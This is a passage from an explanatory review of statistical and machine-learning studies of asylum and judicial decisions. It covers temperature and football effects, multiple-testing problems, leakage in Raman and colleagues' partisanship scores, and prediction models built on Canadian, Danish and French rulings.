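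Comparing judges with their own averages introduces a small error, however. If a judge grants 20 of 100 claims, the 99 decisions other than a given one include 19 grants if that claim was granted and 20 if it was denied. The next decision will be a grant about 19.2% of the time after a grant and 20.2% after a denial, even if earlier decisions don't affect later ones. A researcher could mistake this gap for the gambler's fallacy. With 1,000 decisions, it shrinks to 0.1 percentage points. Counting grants in the previous five decisions avoids the error because the count excludes the current decision and all later ones.

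### The dispute over temperature

Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, analyzed about 207,000 asylum cases from January 2000 through late summer 2004. They controlled for the judge, the applicant's nationality, the season in each city, air pollution and other weather. A day that was 10°F hotter lowered the grant rate by 1.075 percentage points, or 6.55% of the average, even though judges worked in air-conditioned buildings.

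Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found several errors in Heyes and Saberian's analysis. They had matched seven courts to weather data from distant cities, including the court in Arlington, Virginia, which they matched to Arlington, Texas. They averaged the weather from 6 a.m. to 4 p.m. Greenwich time, which is 1 a.m. to 11 a.m. in New York in winter. Every case from 2001 was dropped because carbon monoxide readings were missing. The data also included withdrawn (20%) and abandoned (7%) applications, which they counted as denials.

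Spamann corrected these problems in stages. The confidence intervals below give the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, allowing for correlation among cases from the same city.

| Version of the analysis | Effect of 10°F on the grant rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As published | −1.07 points | −1.88 to −0.31 |
| Correct locations and hours | −0.67 | −1.45 to 0.20 |
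| Improved handling of pollution data | −0.48 | −1.14 to 0.04 |
| Grants and denials only | −0.39 | −1.50 to 0.66 |
| Extended to 1990–2019 | +0.30 | −0.01 to 0.82 |

The last version covers 606,754 decisions and uses the weather on the hearing date. The original used the weather on the date the judge completed the case, a date the judge can choose when ruling in writing after the hearing. With six times as many years of data, the estimated effect changed sign, and the confidence interval excludes an effect as large as the original estimate in either direction.

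*Correction to "Temperature and Decisions" and Reply to Spamann* (Heyes and Saberian, 2022) corrected errors but maintained that the main results were "qualitatively unchanged". Its new estimate of −0.97 points depended on excluding Chinese applicants, about a quarter of the cases, whom the original study had included. When Spamann put them back, the estimate shrank to −0.37 and was no longer statistically significant.

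The reply justified excluding Chinese cases by citing the special rules for people fleeing forced abortion or sterilization, which capped the number of grants and made many Chinese claims more clear-cut. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the exchange and found this unconvincing. If the rules had left judges little discretion, their grant rates for Chinese applicants should have been similar, but the rates varied as widely as for other applicants. Temperature should also have had almost no effect on Chinese cases, but the same method produced a strong effect in the opposite direction, with more grants on hotter days.

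Heyes and Saberian accepted that their result did not hold in the decades before and after their study. Roodman concluded that the only viable explanation for all the results was "filtration", meaning that researchers and journals tend to select striking findings, perhaps without realizing it. The original study had passed placebo tests, in which the effect disappeared when the researchers used weather from another day. Roodman noted that such tests can't distinguish a real effect from a coincidence, because using another day's weather would make either one disappear.

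Evidence from other courts is mixed. Heyes and Saberian also found that California's parole board granted parole less often on hot days in 2012–15, but Roodman found no clear effect in 2016–19. Spamann found no clear effect in US federal sentencing, and *The Effect of Outside Temperature on Criminal Court Sentencing Decisions* (Evans and Siminski, 2021) found essentially no effect in 2.8 million Australian criminal cases. Roodman also cites studies from Texas and India that found harsher outcomes on hot days. Temperature may therefore affect decisions in some legal systems, but the evidence that it influences US asylum decisions has not held up.

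### Football results

Chen and Loecher examined 22,294 asylum decisions made on Mondays after National Football League games between 1993 and 2013. They didn't know which judges followed football, so they matched each court to the team with the most local Facebook fans.

Judges granted 40.8% of claims after football wins and 37.1% after losses, a gap of 3.7 points. Much of this gap comes from differences between judges, as do the runs in the two-judge example. If cities with successful teams also have more generous judges, those judges will make more of the decisions that follow wins. Comparing each judge's decisions after wins with the same judge's decisions after losses reduced the gap to 1.9 points, and further controls reduced it to between 1.3 and 1.4. The published version, Chen and Loecher (2025), reports 1.4 points. In the 2019 draft, the standard error of that estimate is 0.7 or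 0.8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 3 points.

The effect came mainly from losses, especially unexpected ones. When a team lost a game it had been expected to win by at least four points, the grant rate fell by 2.5 percentage points. Chen and Loecher copied this test from earlier research that linked such upsets to domestic violence, which gave them less freedom to search for a version that showed an effect. A study of Louisiana juvenile courts also found longer sentences after upset losses by the state university's team.

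They also checked for chance findings in other ways. Wins did not predict whether applicants had lawyers, had filed defensively or came from China, so the mix of cases seemed similar after wins and losses. They also looked for effects on the Friday before each game, when the result could not yet matter. One method gave an effect of 0.1 points and another gave −1.6. Neither was statistically significant, but an error of 1.6 points is larger than the effect they were trying to confirm.

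Chen and Loecher also found the pattern in federal criminal sentencing, where judges were 0.6 percentage points less likely to send a defendant to prison after a win. The effect of upset losses was statistically significant only for judges born in the state where they worked, who were more likely to be fans. But the difference between the estimates for these judges (2.0 points) and the others (1.1 points) could easily be chance, since each estimate has a standard error of 0.8.

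The claim that football results mainly affect asylum seekers without lawyers has a similar weakness. A win raised their grant rate by 3.7 percentage points in one model and 2.7 in another, compared with 0.6 for applicants with lawyers. But only 2,224 of the decisions involved people without lawyers, and the difference between the two groups was significant only at the 10% level. An upset loss seemed to lower the grant rate for people without lawyers by 6.6 points. If upset losses preceded 7% of their cases, as they did in the whole sample, that estimate is based on about 155 decisions and amounts to roughly ten extra denials.

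The random forest in this study predicted criminal sentences, not asylum decisions. To separate weather and football from place and time, the researchers first predicted the weather and football features from legally relevant and background information, then gave the forest only the part left unexplained. Some of these features still helped to predict sentences. The method reduces the problem of correlated features, but the result doesn't show that the same factors affect asylum judges.

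### How many factors a researcher could try

Asylum records contain the date and place of each decision, and often the hour, so a researcher can link them to almost anything that varies by day or city. Chen's slides on AI and asylum list effects of lunchtime, defendants' initials, birthdays, elections and the order of cases, some of them found in other courts. The draft paper on football alone tests wins, losses, three kinds of close or surprising result, home games, playoffs, and the presence and amount of rain, snow and wind.

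A researcher who tests ten factors, each measured in two ways, for three groups of applicants and in two periods, runs 120 tests. If none of the factors had any effect, about six tests would still be significant at the usual 5% level. With just 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

False positives can outnumber real discoveries even when some factors do matter. Suppose 10 of 100 factors have a small real effect, and a study has a 30% chance of detecting each one. It will find about three of them, along with four or five of the 90 that have no effect. About 60% of the statistically significant findings will be false.

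Real effects that reach statistical significance will also tend to be overestimated. If football changed the grant rate by 0.5 percentage points and the standard error were 0.75, an estimate would have to reach about 1.5 points, three times the true effect, to be significant.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, an estimate must be about three standard errors from zero to pass. The main football effect is about two standard errors from zero and the upset-loss effect about 2.3, so neither would pass. The effect of upset losses on people without lawyers is right at the threshold. This correction is strict when tests overlap, as these do, and failing it doesn't show that football has no effect. But the safeguards described above don't adjust for the number of factors tried. The gambler's fallacy finding is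 more convincing because psychological theory predicted its direction and the researchers found it in three occupations.

The effect of weather remains disputed for the same reason. Chen and Loecher found that snow lowered the grant rate by 1.0 percentage point and high winds, which occurred on only 0.3% of days, lowered it by 2.3. Rain had no clear effect, and heavier snow didn't lower the rate further. Spamann, who used more years of data and measured weather differently, found that six weather variables taken together had no significant effect.

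### Small effects beside large differences

Even taken at face value, all of these estimates are much smaller than the differences between judges. Spamann calculated that the gap between judges at the 75th and 25th percentiles of generosity was more than 20 points, after adjusting for nationality, type of application, weather and other factors.

| Change in circumstances | Estimated change in the grant rate |
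|---|---|
| A day 10°F hotter | +0.3 points, not clearly different from zero |
| Snow | −1.0 |
| A win instead of a loss by the local team | +1.4 |
| An upset loss | −2.5 |
| A judge at the 75th percentile instead of the 25th | More than +20 |

The difference between these two judges is at least 14 times the football effect. For the 11,193 decisions made after wins, an extra 1.4 points would mean about 157 more grants over 20 seasons, or about eight a year across the country. The gambler's fallacy could have a larger effect. If it changed 5% of decisions, its upper limit, grant rates would differ by 10 points between cases that follow a grant and cases that follow a denial. Even that is at most half the gap between the two judges, and a judge's general tendencies affect an applicant whatever happened in the previous case.

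## Scoring judges for consistency and decisions for partisanship

The studies of weather and football tested one outside influence at a time, while Raman and colleagues tried to measure the combined effect of judges and politics. They scored each judge for consistency with colleagues and each decision for partisanship, and reported that the two scores explained 58.5% of the variation in asylum decisions. They concluded that outcomes depend mostly on the political climate and the judge, "not the individual merits of the case". But they had calculated both scores from the same decisions, so the 58.5% is almost no evidence about bias.

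### How the scores work

Raman and colleagues treated cases as similar if they had the same applicant nationality, court and five-year period. They scored each decision by comparing it with similar cases:

consistency of a decision = (similar cases in which other judges made the same decision) / (all similar cases that other judges decided)

partisanship of a decision = (similar cases with the opposite outcome under a different political climate) / (all similar cases under a different political climate)

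A judge's cohort consistency is the average of the first score over all of that judge's cases. The political climate consists of the president's party and the party that won the state in the last presidential election, and it changes if either one does. If neither changed during the five years, there may be no cases to compare.

Suppose a judge in Miami grants asylum to a Colombian. Other judges granted asylum in 60 of 200 similar cases, so the decision's consistency is 0.30. If judges did not grant asylum in 80 of 100 similar cases under a different political climate, the decision's partisanship is 0.80.

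The published formulas are slightly unclear. The partisanship formula has an equals sign where the explanation calls for opposite decisions, though the results fit the explanation. Raman and colleagues also describe consistency as the share of other judges who agree, but the formula counts cases, so a judge with many similar cases has more weight.

### Counterfactual fairness applied to judges

The scores adapt an idea from machine learning. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. For a prediction Ŷ, their condition is

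P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

where A is the person's group and X is everything else on record. The left side is the chance of outcome y for a person with facts x in group a. The right side is the chance for the same person if the group were a′ instead.

Calculating the right side requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each fact affects the others. A researcher uses the person's record to estimate the relevant unrecorded facts, changes the person's group, and then works out what else would change.

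Raman and colleagues changed the judge or the political climate instead of the applicant's group. In an asylum case, the full method would keep the applicant's testimony and documents the same and change only the judge. Raman and colleagues had no data on the evidence and built no causal model, so they used other people's cases as a substitute. Kusner and colleagues warn that comparing different people who match on recorded facts is not equivalent to the full method. If one Colombian wins and another loses before a different judge, the judges may disagree, or the first applicant may have had better evidence.

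*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that any version of the method also depends on a choice about which imagined worlds are close enough to the real one. Here, two people count as similar if they share a nationality, court and period, even if one is a detained man without a lawyer and the other is a free woman with one. Raman and colleagues argue that using only a few variables gets around the missing evidence. That would be reasonable for comparing judges' averages, since random assignment should give judges of the same court similar mixtures of claims, but random assignment doesn't make any two cases alike.

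### What "58.5% explained" means

The 58.5% comes from a simple model that predicts a grant if the weighted sum of the two scores is high enough. The study used random forests for other purposes. Raman and colleagues also tested the scores separately, including the consistency of each decision before averaging by judge.

| Scores in the model | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess "deny") | 87.1% | −0.148 |
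| Judge's cohort consistency | 87.0% | −0.156 |
| Consistency of the decision | 95.0% | 0.522 |
| Partisanship | 95.5% | 0.592 |
| Partisanship and cohort consistency | 95.4% | 0.585 |

R² compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for every case. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the average scores 0. When every prediction is a plain yes or no, R² depends only on the share of wrong predictions and the grant rate *p*:

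R² = 1 − (share wrong) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

With a grant rate of 12.9%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.112. Always guessing "deny" is wrong 12.9% of the time, which gives 1 − 0.129/0.112, or −0.15, matching the table. The two-score model is wrong 4.6% of the time, which gives 0.59. The 58.5% is therefore the 95.4% accuracy on another scale, and doesn't separately measure how much politics or judges influenced decisions.

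Cohort consistency does not contribute to it either. The model using partisanship alone did slightly better than the one using both scores, though the two models used somewhat different cases. Raman and colleagues attribute the whole 58.5% to partisanship in one place and to both scores in another.

### How the scores reveal the decision

Suppose politics has no effect, and judges grant 10% of the claims in a group of similar cases whichever party is in power. If a judge grants a claim, 90% of the similar cases under the other party had the opposite outcome, so the decision scores 0.9 for partisanship. If the judge denies it, the score is 0.1, so anyone who knows the score can tell what the judge decided.

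| Grant rate under every government | Score of a grant | Score of a denial |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A model that predicts a grant whenever the score is above 0.5 would be right in every case in the first three groups and wrong in every case in the last. It would be more accurate if fewer cases came from groups where most people win. Only 12.9% of all cases ended in a grant, so such groups are probably uncommon, and 95% accuracy is unsurprising.

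Raman and colleagues acknowledge the leakage but say they avoided using the outcome directly, because the scores measure agreement with a decision rather than whether it was a grant or a denial. But when nearly all applicants are denied asylum, a decision that disagrees with most others is a grant.

Their own results support this explanation. The consistency of a single decision contains no information about politics, yet it predicts outcomes almost as well as partisanship does. Averaging it over a judge's cases removes most of the information about any one decision, and the model then does no better than a constant guess. Leakage is enough to explain this difference, though Raman and colleagues suggest that judges may be fairly consistent overall, with a few unusual cases.

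Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, list this kind of error among eight types of leakage. In their example, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. In their survey, leakage of various types affected 294 papers in 17 fields.

Even without a prediction model, the partisanship score is a poor measure of political influence. Judges who grant 10% of claims under one party and 30% under the other have an average score of 0.34, barely above the 0.32 for judges who grant 20% under both. Judges who grant 50% under both parties average 0.50, despite showing no difference between governments. If a lottery decided every case with a 12.9% chance of a grant, the average would be 0.22, higher than the 0.18 in the real data.

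This also casts doubt on the study's political explanation for changes over time. The average partisanship score rose from about 1992, leveled off in the early 2000s and rose again from 2014. Raman and colleagues link these changes to political polarization and to national unity after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But they also note that the score and the grant rate moved together. Even without political influence, a rise in the grant rate from 5% to 20% would increase the average score from about 0.10 to 0.32.

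The researchers used random forests to find which features were associated with high partisanship, and included the decision among the inputs. The decision had an importance of 0.63, far higher than any other listed feature, as expected from how the score is defined. Lower partisanship scores for detained people and Central Americans may likewise mean only that these groups rarely win.

### Why judges who deny almost everyone look consistent

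Across judges, cohort consistency and the grant rate had a correlation of −0.82, so judges who granted less asylum generally had higher scores. The formula makes this likely wherever most people lose. If a judge grants a share *r* of claims and colleagues grant a share *q* of similar ones, the judge's score is

*rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)

| Judge's grant rate | Colleagues grant 10% | Colleagues grant 50% | Colleagues grant 70% |
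|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Where colleagues grant 10% of claims, a judge who denies everyone scores higher than one who also grants 10%. The score is also hard to compare between courts, although Raman et al. wanted a measure that would work across places and times. A judge who grants 30% scores 0.66 in the first court and 0.42 in the third. Where colleagues grant half of all claims, every judge scores 0.50, even if all the judges would decide each case the same way.

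The average score in the study was 0.79. Deciding cases at random, with a 12.9% chance of granting asylum in each, would produce an average of 0.78, so the study's score is not evidence that judges usually agree about the same applicant.

Raman and colleagues note that a court such as El Paso, where judges rarely grant asylum, would have high consistency and low partisanship whether or not its decisions were right. Falling grant rates would have the same effect nationally. TRAC reports that the share of decisions granting asylum fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 5.5% in June 2026. If the whole country were one group in which all judges had the same grant rate, consistency would have risen from 0.53 to 0.90 without judges becoming more careful or more alike.

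Raman and colleagues recommend that EOIR examine groups of judges with low consistency, identify outliers and give them more training and supervision. That would mainly single out judges who grant more asylum. Female judges averaged 0.767 for consistency and male judges 0.804, a gap they link to women's higher grant rates. The researchers warn that statistical outlier tests can unfairly label members of a minority as abnormal, but their recommendation carries the same risk.

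They could also explain little of the variation in consistency from other features. The forest had an R² of only 0.05, and they advise readers to be skeptical of the associations they found. Only membership in the New York bar was significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of tests. The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of about 190, presumably judges, so the millions of cases add little certainty here.

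Computing limits also restricted the forests. Raman and colleagues trained each forest on only 5,000 data points, about 0.1% of the dataset, and each tree on at most 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 cases would include only about 129 grants. They repeated the training 1,000 times, which shows how stable the results are, but a forest trained on so few cases can still miss patterns that appear only in particular combinations of court, nationality and judge.

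### Most of the cases were not asylum claims

Raman and colleagues describe their data as defensive asylum cases, but the dataset is far too large to contain only those. The completed cases of every kind listed in the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *New Cases and Total Completions* (2025) add up to 5,874,223 for fiscal years 1983 through 2021, within 2% of the study's total.

The study includes nearly 300,000 proceedings for 2005, its busiest year. According to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *FY 2006 Statistical Year Book* (2007), the courts received 16,619 defensive asylum applications in fiscal year 2005. They completed 60,654 asylum cases, defensive and affirmative, including 11,759 grants and 19,167 denials. In 74% of all completed proceedings, the person had not applied for any relief from removal.

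Some of the study's "grants" probably weren't asylum either. In the agency's counts for 2002–2006 and 2015–2021 (the later ones from *Asylum Decisions*, 2025), asylum grants equaled about 6% of completed cases, less than half the study's 12.9%. All forms of relief together made up 12% to 16% of judges' decisions between 2002 and 2006, so the study may have counted other relief from deportation, such as cancellation of removal, as asylum.

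In fiscal year 2005, judges ordered 100,994 people removed after they missed their hearings, 38% of all decisions. Two Texas courts, Harlingen and San Antonio, accounted for just over half of the cases in which people failed to appear. Including these cases affects the scores because judges who issue many such orders will seem to agree with one another, even though they heard no claims in those cases.

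The same problem exaggerates the apparent benefit of having a lawyer. People who miss their hearings usually have no lawyer, so counting them lowers the unrepresented group's success rate most. In the study, 26.3% of people with lawyers won, compared with 2.7% of those without, almost a tenfold difference. *Refugee Roulette* found a nearly threefold difference among affirmative claims that judges ruled on.

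*An Empirical Study of Political Control over Immigration Adjudication* (Kim and Semet, 2020) uses a narrower dataset of more than 830,000 removal proceedings that judges decided after individual merits hearings between 2001 and 2019. The dataset includes non-asylum cases but leaves out people whose cases never reached such a hearing.

### What a score without leakage would need

The study's basic comparison is still useful because matching cases by nationality, court and period removes some obvious differences between applicants. A better version would begin with actual asylum applications and state how it treats withdrawn and abandoned ones.

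The score for a case would also have to be the same whether the judge granted or denied it. Researchers could calculate each group's grant rate under each political climate from other cases, then take the difference. Everyone in the group with a 10% grant rate under every government would score zero, while everyone in the group with rates of 10% and 30% would score 20 percentage points. To test whether such scores predict decisions, researchers would calculate them from one set of cases and try them on another. If the aim is to forecast, the first set would have to contain only earlier cases.

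Small groups would need care. With 50 cases under each party and a true grant rate of 10% under both, the difference between the observed rates has a standard deviation of 6 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Disparity studies already measure the gap in grant rates between judges in the same court. Estimating from that gap the share of cases those judges would decide the same way requires further assumptions, which a 2026 reanalysis examines.

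A difference in decisions between administrations would still not show that judges had acted for partisan reasons. TRAC notes that grant rates were already falling under President Biden and continued to fall under President Trump, so a simple comparison of the two periods would attribute too much to the change of president. Political influence may well be real, as Raman and colleagues cite Kim and Semet as having found a statistically significant link between the administration in power and judges' removal decisions. But *Executive Control of Agency Adjudication* (Hausman, Ho and colleagues, 2023) found little evidence of partisan effects in the selection of immigration judges, and found that the Attorney General has substantial power through choosing cases and issuing binding precedents. A judge who denies more claims after a new precedent may be following the law, and the date of the decision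 does not show whether the judge was doing that or responding to political pressure.

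## Models that read more of the case: Canada, Denmark and France

American hearing records leave out the evidence, so the data used to train a model includes little beyond the judge, the applicant's nationality and a few dates. In Canada, Denmark and France, researchers can get the texts of many decisions, which describe the case and explain the ruling. If judges rule differently mostly because their cases differ, the judge's identity should matter less once a model has this information. The results so far don't show whether it does, mainly because judges write these texts after deciding.

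### Three methods and 59,112 Canadian decisions

Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, tested whether any of three common methods could separate unfair differences from those the law allows. They used 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022, of which 27.1% were grants. Tribunal members, whom the researchers call judges, made these decisions.

The simplest method compares grant rates by judge, year, city and type of claimant. The second method, clustering, groups decisions by their wording. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and a program uses these to sort the texts into groups. The third method is prediction. The researchers trained random forests on facts that software had extracted from the decisions, and a neural network on the full text.

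| | Grant rates | Clusters | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | From 0% to 100% | Strict and generous judges mostly in different clusters | 73.2% accurate with the judge alone |
| Year | From 2.5% (2000) to 40.1% (2012) | No clear link | Hearing date is the most important feature |
| City | 28.4 points lower in Ottawa than in Winnipeg | No clear link | Low importance |
| Women, minors, LGBTQIA+ claimants | 6 to 14 points below average | No clear link | Gender, age and LGBTQIA+ status have 5.6% of total importance |

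Barale and colleagues concluded that none of the methods can assess whether a decision was fair, partly because they give such different answers. Much of that disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The clusters mostly followed the outcome. Grants made up 7.2% of the decisions in one cluster and 40.6% in the other, which held 89.3% of all the grants in the dataset. Decisions in the first focused on doubts about credibility, while those in the second more often mentioned family ties and vulnerability. A judge who refuses a claim has to explain why, so refusals resemble one another whatever the year or city.

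### Why the judge seemed to add nothing

The random forest that used only the judge's identity was right 73.2% of the time, while always guessing a refusal would be right 72.9% of the time. Barale and colleagues took this to mean that the judge does not strongly predict outcomes. That seems to contradict the judges' grant rates, which range from 0% to 100%.

These findings are compatible because, as in the earlier lookup-table example, accuracy does not reflect differences between judges who all refuse most claims. None of the Canadian judges who decided the most cases granted more than about 45% of claims.

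A smaller test on six judges shows this. Three had refused every claim, and the other three had granted between 42% and 45%. Together they made 592 decisions, of which 427 were refusals, so always guessing a refusal would be right 72.1% of the time. The judge-only forest was right 70.0% of the time. But all 165 grants came from the three more generous judges, who made only 215 of the refusals. If one grant and one refusal are picked at random, the grant comes from the more generous group and the refusal from the other group 49.6% of the time. Otherwise both come from the more generous group. Counting those ties as half gives an AUC of 0.75, the figure Barale and colleagues report, so the judge mattered a great deal in these cases.

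| Inputs | Accuracy, all decisions | Accuracy, six judges | F1, all decisions | F1, six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess refusal) | 72.9% | 72.1% | – | – |
| Judge | 73.2% | 70.0% | 61.6% | 70.3% |
| Claimant's characteristics | 73.0% | 72.4% | 76.7% | 78.4% |
| Judge, dates, city and type of hearing | 73.4% | 79.0% | 80.7% | 87.4% |
| Legal grounds, credibility and explanations | 74.1% | 72.0% | 82.1% | 83.3% |
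| Full model | 79.1% | 77.0% | 89.8% | 93.8% |

F1 combines precision (the share of predicted grants that were correct) and recall (the share of actual grants that the model found). It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1, used in the table, is the average of the F1 scores for grants and refusals.

The full model's F1 rose from 89.8% on all the decisions to 93.8% on the six judges, but its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.0%. These results therefore don't clearly show that judges with extreme records are easier to predict. The paper's text mislabels the 93.8% as accuracy.

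These F1 scores are also hard to interpret because an F1 of 89.8% can't describe the same predictions as an accuracy of 79.1%. With two possible outcomes, macro F1 can never be higher than accuracy on the same predictions. For example, a model that correctly identifies 20 grants and 60 refusals in 100 cases is 80% accurate, but its F1 scores are 67% for grants and 86% for refusals, which average to a macro F1 of 76%.

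One possible explanation is oversampling, which usually means repeating cases with the rarer outcome until the two outcomes are balanced. If Barale and colleagues did this before splitting the data, copies of the same decision could have ended up in both the training and test sets. The accuracy figures are probably more reliable, and they show a gain of 6 points over always guessing the same outcome.

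### Where the legal reasons ranked

Barale and colleagues also grouped the forest's importance scores. Contextual features, such as the judge, dates and city, accounted for 37% of the total. Legal citations, procedure and evidence accounted for 31%, and the claimant's characteristics and the legal reasons for 15% each. The legal reasons included credibility and the ground of persecution, such as religion or political opinion. They ranked below the hearing date and the judge's identity, but not below the city, which had little importance of its own.

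This ranking is weak evidence that judges cared more about the date than about the law. The researchers used impurity importance, which favors features with many values, and there are thousands of possible hearing dates and hundreds of judges but only five legal grounds. When the researchers tested groups of features separately, the legal grounds gave the highest accuracy on the full dataset, although every group was within about one percentage point of always guessing the same outcome.

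The ground of a claim also reveals little about its strength, since strong and weak claims can both be based on religion. Training the full forest with and without the judge's identity could show whether the judge still matters once a model has the other facts, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

### Religion, gender and credibility in Denmark

In Denmark, the Refugee Appeals Board automatically reviews every claim that the Immigration Service rejects. For *Machine Learning and Asylum Adjudications* (2022), Katsikouli, Byrne and colleagues collected about 8,000 published summaries of the Board's decisions from 2003 to 2020. Their software extracted 13 features, including religion, gender, nationality, ethnicity, marital status and political involvement. In the 50 cases they checked by hand, the software got each feature right at least 83% of the time.

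The researchers trained six kinds of classifier on every combination of features, more than 8,000 in all. They used both the full dataset and a balanced one with equal numbers of grants and refusals.

| Classifier | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | About 78% | 44–62% |
| Support vector machine | 22–78% | 42–61% |
| Neural network | Up to 77% | Up to 69% |
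| Decision tree | 83–92% | 44–78% |
| Random forest | Up to 85% | Up to 82% |

Logistic regression, the sixth, did about as well as naive Bayes. The range for the support vector machine suggests about 78% of the decisions were refusals. A model that always predicts a refusal would then score 78%, and one that always predicts a grant would score 22%. The forest's 85% is about 7 points better than always predicting a refusal. On the balanced data, where always predicting a refusal scores 50%, the forest's 82% is 32 points better. Both figures are for the best of thousands of combinations, so luck probably raised them somewhat.

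Katsikouli and colleagues stress that the choice of classifier can change the conclusion. Someone who tried only naive Bayes might conclude that outcomes are unpredictable, while someone who tried only a random forest might suspect bias. The forest's result is not evidence of bias, because many of the features are legally relevant. Religion, for example, had one of the three highest importance scores, and refugee law protects people who face persecution for their religion. Women won slightly more often than men, which could reflect the kinds of persecution they faced.

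The summaries do not identify the judges, so this study can't show whether the judge matters less when a model has more information about the applicant. There is some evidence that Danish judges differ. *Confronting Asylum Decision-making through Prototyping Sensemaking of Data and Participation* (Nielsen, Katsikouli and colleagues, 2021) mentions one member of the Board whose grant rates from 2012 to 2019 differed significantly from those of other judges.

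The University of Copenhagen's *How asylum seeker credibility is assessed by authorities* describes a study which found that the Board's decisions depend on whether the authorities noticed inconsistencies in an applicant's data. But when Katsikouli and colleagues searched the summaries for phrases about inconsistencies, they found them in nearly 40%, and the Board granted asylum almost as often in those cases as in the others. The search could detect mentions of inconsistencies, but not whether the Board considered them serious or accepted the applicant's explanation.

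Human readers found a much stronger link. For *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions* (Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026), two experts in refugee law read 273 of the Board's decisions and recorded whether the Board had believed the applicant. They disagreed on only four of the 200 decisions that they labeled independently. The counts below leave out two cases that the Board sent back for reconsideration.

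| Credibility finding | Board granted asylum | Board upheld the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 58 | 27 |
| Negative | 0 | 132 |
| None | 14 | 40 |

Predicting a grant when the finding is positive and a refusal otherwise would be right in 230 of these 271 cases, or 85%, compared with 73% for always predicting a refusal. That gain of about 11 points is nearly twice the gain Dunn and colleagues got from knowing the judge in the American data.

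Credibility did not settle every case, because a person can tell the truth about the past without being in danger on return. The researchers report that the credibility finding was absent or contradicted the outcome in 41.5% of cases, but the figure calculated from their own counts is about 30%. They also tested whether language models could do the experts' work on many more decisions. The models were promising but made inconsistent mistakes, so the researchers warn against relying on a single model.

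### Reasons written after the decision

A credibility finding is part of the decision, so a model that uses it may be detecting the outcome rather than predicting it. This problem, called leakage, can also hide differences between judges.

Suppose two judges each hear 100 claims, with the same mix of strong and weak ones. Judge A believes 20 applicants and Judge B believes 70, and each grants asylum to exactly the applicants they believe. A model given only the judge's identity predicts refusals for A and grants for B, and is right 75% of the time. A model given only the credibility findings is right every time, so adding the judge's identity can't improve it. An applicant would have a 20% chance before Judge A and a 70% chance before Judge B, but someone who compared these models might conclude that the judge is irrelevant once the merits are known.

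To avoid this problem, a model should use only what existed before the decision, such as the application, the interview and the documents. *Danish Asylum Adjudication using Deep Neural Networks and Natural Language Processing* (Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues, 2023) came closer to this than the other asylum studies. The researchers obtained case files from the Danish Refugee Council, a charity, and many of the more recent files included the original application or an interview transcript. They removed the section with the Board's reasoning and trained a neural network on the remaining text of 14,987 files.

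The results were poor. After the researchers set aside 71 cases that the Board had sent back, 84.1% of the remaining files were refusals. The best version of the network was right in 85.2% of test cases, about one point better than always guessing refusal, and identified only 31% of the grants. When the researchers discarded many of the refusals before training, the network identified 57% of the grants, but only 34% of its predicted grants were correct.

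The Canadian neural network, by contrast, had the full text of each decision, including the reasons and the ruling. It was 94.9% accurate, 22 percentage points better than always guessing the same outcome. The two studies differ in too many ways for the gap between their results to measure leakage alone. The Danish network was also small, and a current language model might learn much more from the same files. But leakage would produce a gap like this, and the Canadian result can't be treated as a forecast.

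### Models of single judges

In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) tested the judge's influence more directly, using French child custody cases. French law lists factors for judges to consider when deciding where a child will live but does not set their weights, so judges have a lot of discretion. The data covered 18,937 appeal court rulings from 2007 to 2017. The courts placed the child with the mother in 67.3% of rulings, with the father in 22.3%, and with each parent in turn in the rest.

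A language model extracted facts from the cases, and Zambrano then trained two kinds of model to predict the outcome. He trained each specialist model on one judge's rulings and a generalist model on the rulings of many judges. He replaced the judges' names with codes to comply with French privacy law, which includes a 2019 ban on profiling judges.

The best specialist models reached an F1 of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the generalist, which was trained on 20 to 100 times as many examples. The specialists did not predict other judges' decisions well. Zambrano concluded that judges have stable individual patterns and that the same case could end differently before a different judge.

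The gap between 92.85% and 82.63% probably exaggerates the specialist models' advantage, because it compares the best of several models with a single one. If 20 specialist models were all truly 83% accurate and each was tested on 50 rulings, the highest score would be about 92% by chance. Chance can't explain the whole advantage, though, since Zambrano reports that the specialist models consistently did better.

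A model trained on one judge's decisions may also do badly on another's because their courts may receive different kinds of families, even if both judges would decide every case alike. For example, the share of children living with their mothers was 59% in Bourges and 74% in Montpellier.

Writing habits could have the same effect. Suppose one judge mentions a father's long working hours only when placing the child with the mother, while another mentions them in every case. A model trained on the first judge's decisions would learn that long hours predict placement with the mother, and would make many mistakes on the second judge's cases, even if both judges gave working hours the same weight.

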